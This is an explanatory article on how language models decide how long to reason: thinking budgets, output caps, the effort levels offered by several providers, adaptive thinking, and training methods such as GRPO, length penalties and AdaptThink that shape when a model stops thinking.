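# Thinking modes in AI models: how reasoning length is decided and what happens when the budget runs out

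## What are thinking modes and thinking budgets?

A thinking mode is a setting in which a language model writes out reasoning before it writes its answer. A thinking budget is the target or maximum length that a user or developer sets for that reasoning. Developers offer these controls because longer reasoning takes more time and money but often leads to a better answer. Developers call this generated text "thinking", but the name doesn't settle whether anything like human thought accompanies it.

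### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text in tokens, short units that can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example of "tiktoken is great!", which splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". In English, one token is roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a budget of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words. Token counts vary between developers because each model family splits text differently. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters per token for Claude, the company's family of models.

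*Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, distinguishes regular tokens, which represent language, from control tokens, which have a special function and don't stand for readable text. Thinking modes depend on control tokens because one of them marks where the model's reasoning ends.

A model generates text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the whole sequence so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response, or until some limit stops it.

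The context window limits how much text the model can draw on at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and notes that it includes the response as well as the prompt. Thinking also takes up room in the window, sometimes even after the answer is finished. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 and higher keep the thinking from earlier turns of a conversation in the window, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and earlier models drop it.

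### Why written working helps

Each run of the loop does a limited amount of calculation and produces one token. A model that answers immediately must get from the question to the first token of its answer in one run. If it writes out its working first, each later run can read what the earlier runs produced, so the text stores intermediate results.

An old page of Anthropic's documentation gives the example of 27 × 453. The model splits 453 into 400, 50 and 3, and can then write down 27 × 400 = 10,800, 27 × 50 = 1,350 and 27 × 3 = 81. In the last step it only has to add these three numbers to get 12,231. A wrong figure in the working can also do harm, because the model reads it at every later step. Longer working helps most if the model also goes back and catches such errors.

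OpenAI's o1 writes a long stretch of working before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, compares it with the earlier GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average and GPT-4o solved 12% (9.3% in the announcement's appendix). The gap was smaller on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o scored 88.0%, though a model that already scores 88% has little room to improve. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version, for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks.

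The comparison cannot isolate the effect of o1's reasoning, since OpenAI also trained o1 differently from GPT-4o. A chart in the announcement comes closer, plotting o1's AIME accuracy against the computation it used while answering. Accuracy rises steadily, but the computation axis is logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies the computation used. These are also OpenAI's own results for its own product.

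### The layout of one response

In the simplest case a request and its response form a single sequence with four parts. The example in this table is invented.

| Part | Where it comes from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user | A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. How long is the journey? |
| Thinking block | The model | From 14:50 to 16:50 is 2 hours. From 16:50 to 17:15 is 25 minutes. That makes 2 hours 25 minutes. |
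| End-of-thinking marker | Normally the model | One control token, with no readable text |
| Answer | The model | The journey takes 2 hours and 25 minutes. |

The thinking block is the part of a model's output that holds its working, and the tokens in it are reasoning tokens. The block closes with an end-of-thinking marker, which is a token like any other. A model "decides" how long to think only in the sense that it gives this marker some probability at each point in the working and stops thinking when it generates the marker.

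Software uses the end-of-thinking marker to separate the thinking from the answer. Qwen's sample code for its Qwen3 models, for example, finds the last occurrence of the marker (token 151668) and treats everything up to it as thinking and everything after it as the answer. If there is no marker, the code treats the entire output as the answer, so if a response stopped partway through its thinking, the unfinished thinking would appear as the answer.

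Users of commercial models rarely see the raw block. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs call its models, does not return the text of their reasoning. Anthropic returns either a summary or an empty field, depending on the setting, and bills the block the same way either way. Qwen3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so researchers can read the whole block, cut it at any point and insert the marker by hand. For this reason, most controlled experiments on shortened thinking use open-weight models.

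A model that uses tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, may think again after each result comes back. Its reasoning is then split into several blocks, with tool calls between them.

### One cap for thinking and answer

The output cap is the enforced maximum on everything the model generates in one response, so thinking and the answer share the same allowance. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes it as a hard limit on thinking and response text combined, and OpenAI's equivalent setting also covers both reasoning tokens and visible text.

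Thinking often uses most of the token allowance. A sample usage record in Anthropic's documentation lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 were thinking, leaving 36 for the answer, or fewer than 30 words. A user who saw only the answer could not guess from its length how much the model had generated.

Suppose a developer sets an output cap of 4,000 tokens. If the model finishes thinking after 1,000, it has 3,000 left, which is plenty for most answers. If it finishes after 3,900, it has room for about 75 words, and the answer will probably be cut off. If it is still thinking at token 4,000, it gives no answer, which is known as overflow. OpenAI warns developers that this can happen and that they still pay for the input and reasoning tokens. It advises them to set aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting with its models, because a single problem may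 take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic cautions that a cap chosen for a response without thinking is often too small when the model thinks about hard requests.

A thinking budget is a separate number that applies only to the thinking block. Anthropic's early documentation shows a request with an output cap of 20,000 tokens and a thinking budget of 16,000. If the model keeps to the budget, at least 4,000 tokens remain for the answer. The documentation required the budget to be lower than the cap, but described it as a target that actual use might not match. The system strictly enforced only the cap.

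### Two ways of training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then use two more methods to make it reason before it answers.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen example prompts and responses, which makes it more likely to produce similar responses. If the examples contain long worked solutions, each with a marker at the end of the working, the model learns to write in that form.

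Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model generates and adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from a fixed rule, such as checking whether the final answer to a math problem is correct.

Developers usually use the two methods together. Qwen trained Qwen3 in four stages: fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning with rule-based scores, a second round of fine-tuning that mixed long solutions with ordinary quick responses, and a final round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task. The third stage gave a single model both a thinking and a non-thinking mode. OpenAI has disclosed much less about o1. In its announcement, it attributes abilities such as correcting mistakes and trying another approach when the current one fails to large-scale reinforcement learning,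 but does not explain how the scoring treated length.

### From o1 to adaptive thinking

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text, and its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text. On 24 February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could either answer at once or think first (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning model can think for as long as*, 2025). Anthropic called it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market and let developers set a thinking budget of any size up to the output limit of 128,000 tokens (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Qwen3 followed on 29 April 2025. Developers could control its thinking up to 38,000 tokens, and users could switch thinking on or off between messages with a short command in the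 prompt (Alibaba, 2025). Qwen did not combine both modes in every later model, and Qwen3-Instruct-2507 supports only the non-thinking mode.

In 2026 Anthropic moved away from token budgets. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 it recommended setting an effort level instead, such as low or high, which influences how much the model thinks without fixing a token count. From Claude 4.7 onwards, according to Anthropic's migration advice, the API rejects requests that set a manual thinking budget. The replacement is adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. With a fixed budget, Claude thought every time, but in adaptive mode it may answer easy questions without thinking first. OpenAI's current models also combine user-selected effort levels with a thinking length that varies with the task at any given level.

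### Who decides, how well, and what happens at the limit

The shift from budgets to adaptive thinking changes who decides how long the model thinks. A user can set a budget, a provider can choose a default, and the model can determine the remaining length by when it generates the end-of-thinking marker. Most current products combine all three.

Letting a model decide how long to reason doesn't guarantee that it will decide well, and how well it decides has to be tested. It may generate thousands of tokens on a sum it got right in the first line, or stop early on a problem where another page of working would have exposed a mistake.

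The software around the model determines what happens at the limit. It may stop generation wherever the model is, which is a hard cut, or insert the end-of-thinking marker and make the model answer from what it has, which is a forced transition. Neither event shows whether the model needed more room. In line with this, Anthropic advises developers whose responses hit the output cap to raise the cap if the quality of those responses matters, and to lower the effort if the model was over-thinking.

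## What settings control how much a model thinks?

Developers who call a model through an API can usually influence its thinking by either limiting the number of thinking tokens or choosing a named effort level. FutureSearch, which groups the options this way, notes that they are far from standardised across providers. Google and Anthropic have both moved from token budgets to levels, and OpenAI also uses levels.

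The table shows the settings for recent models in late 2026. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Effort* and OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, and most of the third from Google's *Gemini thinking*. The other rows and the default for Gemini 4 Argon come from *Reasoning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) documentation for Inspect, the software it publishes for testing models.

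| Developer | Control | Levels | Default | Can users turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Effort, plus a separate thinking setting | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high on most models; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | On some models only |
| OpenAI | Reasoning effort | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max (each model accepts some of these) | medium on most models | Only on models that accept none |
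| Google | Thinking level | minimal, low, medium, high (some models lack minimal) | medium on Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon; high on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not completely |
| xAI | Reasoning effort | low, medium, high, and xhigh from Grok 4.6 | high on Grok 4.5 to 4.7 | Not on Grok 4.5 to 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | Reasoning effort | low, high, max | high | Yes |
| Mistral | Reasoning effort | none, high | none | Yes, and it starts off |

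### Adaptive thinking and effort in Claude

Anthropic has separate settings for two things that other developers control together. The thinking setting determines whether Claude can think, and the effort setting influences how much work it does. On current models, the thinking setting is usually adaptive, so Claude may think for some answers in a conversation and not for others.

Anthropic says that when Claude uses tools, the first request after a new user message usually contains most of the reasoning, and later requests that only process tool results may contain none, even at xhigh or max effort. Thinking per request also tends to shrink as a conversation grows. No effort level guarantees a thinking block. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, written for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, says in one place that Claude "almost always" thinks at high effort, but its table of effort levels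 says that Claude always does.

At low effort, Claude thinks as little as possible and skips thinking for simple tasks. At medium, it may still skip thinking for simple queries, and at high it thinks on most requests that benefit from it. At xhigh, which Anthropic intends for coding and other tool-based tasks that run for more than half an hour, Claude thinks more often and more deeply. The max level doesn't constrain how long Claude thinks.

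Effort also affects what Claude does outside the thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a higher level makes Claude read more files, run more tests and do more of a task before checking in with the user. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask for missing context than to spend tokens finding it. The article gives an example, not a benchmark result, in which the same prompt produces roughly seven times more tokens at high effort. It recommends raising effort if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and choosing a larger model if Claude had all the context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

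Anthropic says that the effort setting barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten those of Claude Opus 5. It recommends asking for shorter replies in the prompt.

### Defaults and models that always think

Changing models can change how much thinking a developer gets, even if they never touch these settings. When a request doesn't set an effort level, Claude Opus 5 uses high effort and Opus 5.5 uses medium. When a request has no thinking setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't think, but Sonnet 5 uses adaptive thinking. AWS warns customers that an application moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 without any other changes will start to produce thinking tokens, which they will pay for.

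The options for turning thinking off also vary. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists several models that always have thinking available, including Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. For these models, the API rejects requests to disable it. Fable 5.2 works the same way.

Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 let a developer disable thinking, but only at high effort or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has its own `between_tools` setting, which removes the thinking before a response and leaves short progress notes between tool calls. The API returns those notes as thinking blocks, so a count of the blocks could make it look as if the model was still reasoning normally.

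Disabling thinking can also cause errors in the answer. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 with thinking off occasionally writes a tool call into its visible text, where the call never runs, or leaves internal tags in the reply. This happens most often in tool-heavy work such as search, and instructions not to think or reason make the stray tags more common. Anthropic recommends leaving thinking on and lowering the effort instead.

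### Prompt wording as a second control

Users can also ask for more or less thinking in ordinary language. A developer can put the instruction in a single message or in the system prompt, the standing text that applies to a whole conversation. Anthropic suggests "Please think hard before responding" to encourage thinking and "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. An agent, a program that uses the model to carry out a task over many steps, could add the first phrase to requests for a plan and the second to requests for routine confirmation.

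Prompt wording controls thinking less reliably than the effort setting. Anthropic says that results can depend on the exact phrase, and that the phrase meant to discourage thinking doesn't reliably reduce it on Haiku 5.5. It advises developers to set the effort level first and add prompt guidance only if the model still thinks too often or too rarely. It then recommends comparing samples with and without the guidance, both for answer quality and for the number of thinking blocks. AWS adds that telling Claude to think less may make it worse at tasks that benefit from reasoning.

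In long conversations, asking for more or less thinking in the latest message has an advantage over changing the effort level because it preserves the prompt cache, which stores processed text for later requests to reuse. The effort level becomes part of the prompt, so changing it for the whole request can make the stored text unusable. In an Anthropic example with three questions about a passage from a book, the second request reuses 3,546 stored tokens. The third changes the effort from medium to low, reuses none and has to store all 3,546 again. Several newer Claude models also allow the effort level to change partway through a conversation without affecting the stored text.

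### OpenAI's levels, pro mode and router

OpenAI offers the most levels, from `none` to `max`, but a given model may not support all of them. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support `none`, and GPT-6.1 Sol supports neither `none` nor `minimal`. OpenAI recommends `none` for work where speed matters most and reasoning adds nothing, such as voice applications or simple classification. It suggests `medium` for most workloads and advises developers to use `xhigh` only if their own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra time and cost.

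OpenAI's models also vary how much they think with the task at any given level. UK AISI warned Inspect users that the level is only an upper limit for GPT-5.6 models, so these models may produce no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at a high setting.

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a second control, reasoning mode, which can be set to standard or pro. Mode and effort are independent, so a developer can request pro mode at medium effort. OpenAI says pro mode performs "more model work" for difficult tasks and that all the tokens involved are charged at the model's normal rate. That description doesn't specify whether the extra work is one longer chain of reasoning, several attempts or something else. UK AISI says pro requests can run for several minutes, so Inspect processes them in the background by default.

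In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router, a component that checks each message and sends it either to a fast model or to one that reasons first. The router has to choose before either model starts to write, so if it mistakes a hard question for an easy one, the fast model has to answer it. With adaptive thinking, by contrast, the model that answers the question also determines how long to think, and it can continue or stop as the working develops. OpenAI's API guide doesn't settle whether ChatGPT still uses a router, because it covers requests in which the developer has already named a model.

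### Gemini and the open-weight models

Google calls its version of adaptive thinking "dynamic thinking". By default, Gemini models adjust how much they reason to the complexity of the request, and the thinking level raises or lowers that amount. When Google introduced the levels, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) described them as a simpler way to control the maximum depth of thinking, and as "relative guidelines" rather than strict token guarantees.

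Users can't turn thinking off in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the smaller models have a minimal level that is close to off, but Google says they may still reason very briefly on complex tasks. Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash don't support minimal, so their lowest level is low.

The older Gemini 2.5 models use token budgets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a budget of 128 to 32,768 thinking tokens, and 2.5 Flash accepts 0 to 24,576. A value of 0 turns thinking off in Flash, and −1 selects dynamic thinking. Google Cloud's *Thinking* notes that at 0 the API returns no thought content, but "reasoning-style text" might remain in the output. A thinking-token count of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

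For open-weight models, the available control also depends on the software that runs them. Qwen3 has a switch, enable_thinking, in its chat template, which converts a conversation into the sequence the model reads. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. On Fireworks, a company that hosts models for developers, effort can be set to "none" for DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models but not for gpt-oss. UK AISI also cautions that Inspect's effort setting does nothing for some open-weight models because they have no adjustable effort.

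The defaults for these models range from maximum thinking to none. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 both default to max, while Mistral's reasoning models have thinking off by default. Comparing models "at default settings" could therefore mean testing one at its highest thinking setting and another with thinking off.

### Why developers moved from token counts to effort

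A developer who sets a token budget has to choose it before knowing how hard each request will be. For models that still use budgets, Anthropic recommends starting near the minimum of 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones, then adjusting. This can work for an application that handles one kind of request. It suits a general assistant less well, because the next message may be a greeting or a proof, and Claude would think before answering either.

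Anthropic considers adaptive thinking a strong fit for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, and for long tasks in which the need for reasoning changes from step to step, because the model can reason where it is likely to help. An effort level also applies to more of a long task than a thinking budget does. An agent may spend many of its tokens on tool calls and on checking its work, and a budget that counts only thinking tokens doesn't limit those.

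Budgets were also approximate. Anthropic's was a target, Google Cloud calls its own a soft limit, and Google says a model may go over or under it. In sample outputs from Google Cloud, requests with a budget of 1,024 tokens used 886 and 908 thinking tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, an equation that factors in one line. These are only documentation examples, but they show that a request can stay within its budget and still use far more thinking than the problem seems to need.

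There is less public evidence that adaptive thinking gives better results. AWS, which sells access to Claude, says that it "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget, but gives no figures.

Anthropic says that manual budgets remain useful when a workload needs predictable response times or precise control over thinking costs. Newer Claude models reject these budgets, so a developer who needs a firm limit can only use the output cap.

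The change also gives the provider more control over what the setting means. A budget of 10,000 tokens is the same number on every model, even if models use it differently, but the provider sets the meaning of "high" through training and can change it with each release.

### The same level on different models

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the same level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same five levels as Sonnet 5, but Anthropic calibrated them differently. Medium effort on Sonnet 5 is comparable to high effort on Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 follows the lower levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, doing what the user asked and little more. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers retest several levels after changing models instead of carrying over the old setting.

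The names have even less in common across companies. Inspect accepts seven values, from none to max, and maps them to the settings each provider offers. For Gemini 3 and later models, it turns high, xhigh and max into high. For Mistral's reasoning models, it turns every value except none into high. DeepSeek's own servers treat xhigh as high, but Inspect sends them max instead, so xhigh leads to a different setting when a request goes through Inspect. UK AISI records that DeepSeek-V4-Pro currently runs low-effort requests at high effort.

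Older models that accept only token budgets create a further problem, because the software between the user and the model has to turn a word into a number. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, does this with a formula:

budget = clamp(output cap × ratio, 1,024, 128,000)

The ratio depends on the level. The clamp raises results below 1,024 to 1,024 and lowers results above 128,000 to 128,000. Inspect instead uses fixed budgets when it sends requests directly to Gemini 2.5 models and to Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5. The table compares OpenRouter's budgets at three output caps with Inspect's.

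| Level | OpenRouter's ratio | Budget with a cap of 4,000 | Budget with a cap of 20,000 | Budget with a cap of 64,000 | Inspect's fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 0.1 | 1,024 | 2,000 | 6,400 | 2,048 |
| low | 0.2 | 1,024 | 4,000 | 12,800 | 4,096 |
| medium | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| high | 0.8 | 3,200 | 16,000 | 51,200 | 16,000 |
| xhigh or max | 0.95 | 3,800 | 19,000 | 60,800 | 32,000 |

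With an output cap of 20,000 tokens, the two methods nearly agree up to high effort. With a cap of 64,000, OpenRouter's medium budget is twice Inspect's high budget. With a cap of 4,000, OpenRouter's minimal and low settings become the same, and a model that used its whole xhigh budget would have 200 tokens, or about 150 words, left for the answer. Under OpenRouter's formula, a developer who raises the output cap to make room for a longer answer also raises the thinking budget, and at xhigh effort 95% of the added room goes to thinking.

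Other intermediaries use different scales. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, for instance, describes levels from minimal through max that map to budgets of 1,024 to 32,768 tokens.

Setting reasoning effort to "none" doesn't always turn thinking off. If a user of Inspect selects it for Claude Opus 5.5, which always has thinking available, the software omits the thinking setting and the model reasons at its configured effort, or at the default of medium. Several hosting services don't recognise "none", so Inspect sends them no effort setting and the provider's default applies. A test meant to measure a model without thinking may therefore measure it with thinking on. UK AISI notes that some models report their reasoning tokens, and a count above zero would reveal the mistake.

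## How does a model learn when to stop thinking?

A model stops thinking when it generates the end-of-thinking marker, so it has to learn when to generate that marker. Developers shape this mainly through the examples they train the model on and how they score its attempts. An effort setting works only if training has linked it to longer or shorter thinking.

### The chance of stopping at each token

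Let h be the probability that the model gives the marker at one step. Thinking continues past that step with probability 1 − h. To last past t tokens it has to continue t times in a row, so the probabilities multiply:

P(thinking lasts past t tokens) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Suppose h is 0.001 at every step. The model thinks for 1,000 tokens on average, but its chance of exceeding 2,000 is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%. Half of its attempts end within about 700 tokens, and about one in 55 runs past 4,000. The same model can therefore think for very different lengths on the same question. Small changes in h have a large effect on the longest attempts. If h doubles to 0.002, the average halves to 500 tokens, while the chance of exceeding 2,000 falls from 13.5% to 1.8%.

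In a real model, h changes from token to token. It should be close to zero in the middle of a calculation and much higher after a line that states a result. Writing "Wait, let me check that" makes the marker less likely over the next few steps than writing "So the answer is 142" does. Training can therefore shorten thinking either by making the marker more likely at a given point or by making the model less likely to write sentences that prolong its thinking.

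Supervised fine-tuning gives h its starting values. A worked solution with 5,000 tokens of thinking contains 5,000 places where the next token was something else and one where it was the marker, so the model learns to stop roughly where its examples stopped. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which most of the experiments below use, are small open-weight models that learned this way from about 800,000 examples to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the version with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) thinks about MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. The model averaged 1,199 tokens even on the easiest of the set's five difficulty levels.

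### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning then moves h away from its starting values. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several attempts at each problem and the training software scores them. The software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Training makes every token in an above-average attempt more likely, including the marker at the point where it appeared, and those in a below-average attempt less likely.

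The simplest scoring rule gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *TACLer* (Lai and Nissim, 2026) uses this rule. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same arrangement, in which the model can generate any number of tokens before answering and is scored only on the final answer.

Under this rule, length matters only if it affects correctness. Training favours later stopping if the model is right more often when it checks its working. But if a 500-token attempt and a 5,000-token attempt are both right, they get the same score, so nothing pushes the model towards the shorter one. On an easy problem where every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem and can go on using thousands of tokens to solve it.

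### Charging for length

A length penalty gives the model a reason to stop. The simplest version subtracts a charge for each token:

reward = correctness − λ × length

The weight λ sets how much reward the model loses for each token of thinking. In this invented example, λ is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, and each cell shows the average reward with the accuracy in brackets.

| Problem | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Best length |
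|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.91 (0.99) | 1,000 |
| Medium | 0.58 (0.60) | 0.71 (0.75) | 0.70 (0.78) | 2,000 |
| Hard | 0.08 (0.10) | 0.16 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.40) | 4,000 |
| Too hard for the model | −0.02 (0) | −0.04 (0) | −0.08 (0) | 1,000 |

On the medium problem, going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raises accuracy by 0.03 but adds 0.04 to the length penalty, so 2,000 is best. If λ were below 0.015, 4,000 tokens would be best, and if it were above 0.15, 1,000 would be. The same λ can produce different lengths on different problems if the model can identify the kind of problem from the problem itself or from its working so far.

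The last row shows a weakness of this formula. When the model never finds the answer, a short failed attempt scores better than a long one, so training teaches the model to give up early on problems it might later have learned to solve. A developer can avoid this by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies another difficulty, which comes from GRPO. Because GRPO compares attempts within a group, a correct long attempt can fall below the group's average, and training then makes it less likely. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, three with 1,000 tokens and one with 4,000. With λ at 0.02, their rewards are 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.92. The gap is small, but dividing by the standard deviation turns the long attempt's score into about −1.7. That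 is lower than the −1 a wrong answer gets in a group with two right and two wrong answers and no length penalty.

A length penalty can make a model less accurate. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on five sets of maths problems for R1-Distill models that other researchers had trained with length penalties of varying strength. With the penalty at zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 38.2% correctly and used 9,456 tokens on average. At the strongest setting, it answered 33.2% correctly and used 6,039 tokens. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell less, from 53.9% to 51.2%, as its average dropped from 8,604 tokens to 6,910.

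The small model had used 12,736 tokens before any of this training, so its responses became about a quarter shorter even without a penalty. A limit on the length of training attempts could explain the drop.

### Length limits during training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing time when attempts are long. Lai and Nissim cite an estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with room for 32,000 tokens would take at least 70,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. Developers therefore cap the length of each attempt. An attempt that reaches the cap before giving a final answer receives no reward, even if its reasoning was promising.

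Unlike a penalty, a cap of 8,000 tokens gives a correct answer the same reward after 7,900 tokens as after 500, but an attempt that reaches 8,000 earns nothing. The model therefore learns to stop earlier only from problems on which it sometimes runs out of tokens. The cap also doesn't teach the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, because the attempt ends before any answer appears. Learning to do that requires separate training on truncated reasoning.

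Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, recorded the effect while training an R1-Distill model using ordinary GRPO, with a correctness reward and a 16,000-token limit. Responses to MATH-500 at first fell from nearly 4,900 tokens to about 3,500, as the model stopped producing attempts that exceeded the limit and received no reward. They then gradually grew longer again. The limit gave the model no reason to shorten responses that already fit within it.

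A tight limit on response length can waste much of the training. The developers of DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, began with a limit of 8,000 tokens and later raised it to 24,000. According to Lai and Nissim, more than 40% of the attempts in the first stage hit the limit. Even so, across four sets of maths problems, DeepScaleR's accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher than that of the R1-Distill model it started from, and its responses were 34% shorter.

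Lai and Nissim reduced the waste by sorting the training problems according to what the model could already do. They gave the model 8,000 tokens for each problem and recorded whether it answered correctly, answered incorrectly or ran out of tokens. They trained it on the first two groups, sorted the problems again with the improved model and trained again before using the full set. Their model was about as accurate as DeepScaleR with less than half the training computation, and its responses were 43% shorter than those of the R1-Distill model.

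A cap on reasoning length during training affects how long a model reasons later, but doesn't limit it. Gan and colleagues tested a model trained with a method called ThinkPrune under a 4,000-token limit. When allowed 32,000 tokens, it averaged 8,154 on problems from the 2024 AIME. Over all five sets of problems, it averaged 6,039 tokens, the same as the model with the strongest length penalty, but its accuracy was higher, at 36.7% against 33.2%. This is only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that caps are generally better than penalties.

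### How effort levels change the stopping point

The probability of the end-of-thinking marker depends on the whole sequence so far, including any instructions at the top, so an effort level in those instructions can change how long a model thinks. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, take their effort level from a short line in the system prompt. They have to learn in training that thinking usually ends sooner after "low" than after "high".

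A developer could teach this by applying a different length penalty to training prompts marked "low", "medium" and "high". For the medium problem in the invented example, a λ of 0.2 makes 1,000 tokens the best length, 0.02 makes it 2,000 and 0.005 makes it 4,000. With those three penalties, the model would learn a different stopping point for each label. Fine-tuning on short solutions marked "low" and long ones marked "high" could have a similar effect. A developer could also train the model to meet a token budget given as a number in the prompt.

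OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% on the 2024 AIME without tools at low reasoning effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score rose only from 85.9% at low effort to 90.0% at high. On a test of airline customer service, the smaller gpt-oss-20b did worse with more effort, scoring 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high.

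The effort level also affects whether gpt-oss thinks at all. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of reasoning and social bias, found that gpt-oss-120b averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of those responses contained no reasoning. The questions needed little reasoning, and the averages would be far higher on competition maths.

Reasoning effort can be set as a number instead of a word. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, has a continuous effort setting, which *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested at 0.70 and 0.99.

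Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish little about the examples, length penalties or length caps they use to train their models' effort levels. Outsiders can't tell whether "high" on a commercial model comes from a smaller length penalty, longer examples or something else. The experiments below use small open-weight models, so they show which methods can work, but not which ones these companies use.

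### Learning whether to think at all

A model can also skip thinking by producing the end-of-thinking marker as its first token, which leaves the thinking block empty and starts the answer immediately. Whether the model thinks at all therefore depends on the value of h at the first step.

To test whether skipping thinking reduces accuracy, Zhang and colleagues forced a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model to start its response with the end-of-thinking marker. On the three easiest levels of MATH-500, the model was about as accurate without thinking as with it, and on the easiest level it was slightly more accurate without thinking. On the 2024 AIME, skipping thinking cut its accuracy from 53.5% to 24.2%. A model that could recognise easy problems would therefore save tokens with little loss of accuracy.

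Their method, AdaptThink, tries to teach this through a small bonus. Before training, the researchers sample 16 answers to each problem from the original model and record its success rate. During training, the model writes 16 new attempts. The software makes half of them begin with the marker and half with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright". It has to force this split because the original model almost never skips thinking, and a model can't learn from a choice it never makes. Each attempt then receives this score:

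score = correctness − the original model's success rate + δ if the attempt skipped thinking

With the bonus δ set to 0.05, training favours skipping thinking only if doing so lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points, compared both with thinking and with the original model. If the success rates on a problem are 0.93 without thinking and 0.96 with it, the bonus raises the score for skipping to 0.98, so training favours skipping. If the rates are 0.40 and 0.70, the bonus raises the score for skipping only to 0.45, so training favours thinking.

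The trained 7-billion-parameter model skipped thinking on 99.6% of grade-school problems, 76.6% of MATH-500 and 6.3% of AIME. Its responses became 40% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 53% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points.

The choice of δ strongly affected the smaller model. With δ at zero, it skipped thinking on only 0.2% of AIME problems and scored 34.8%. With δ at 0.1, it skipped thinking on 83.5% and scored 26.7%, below the original model's 29.4%. Accuracy rose most with no bonus, so some of AdaptThink's improvement over the original model probably comes from extra training on maths problems rather than better choices about when to think.

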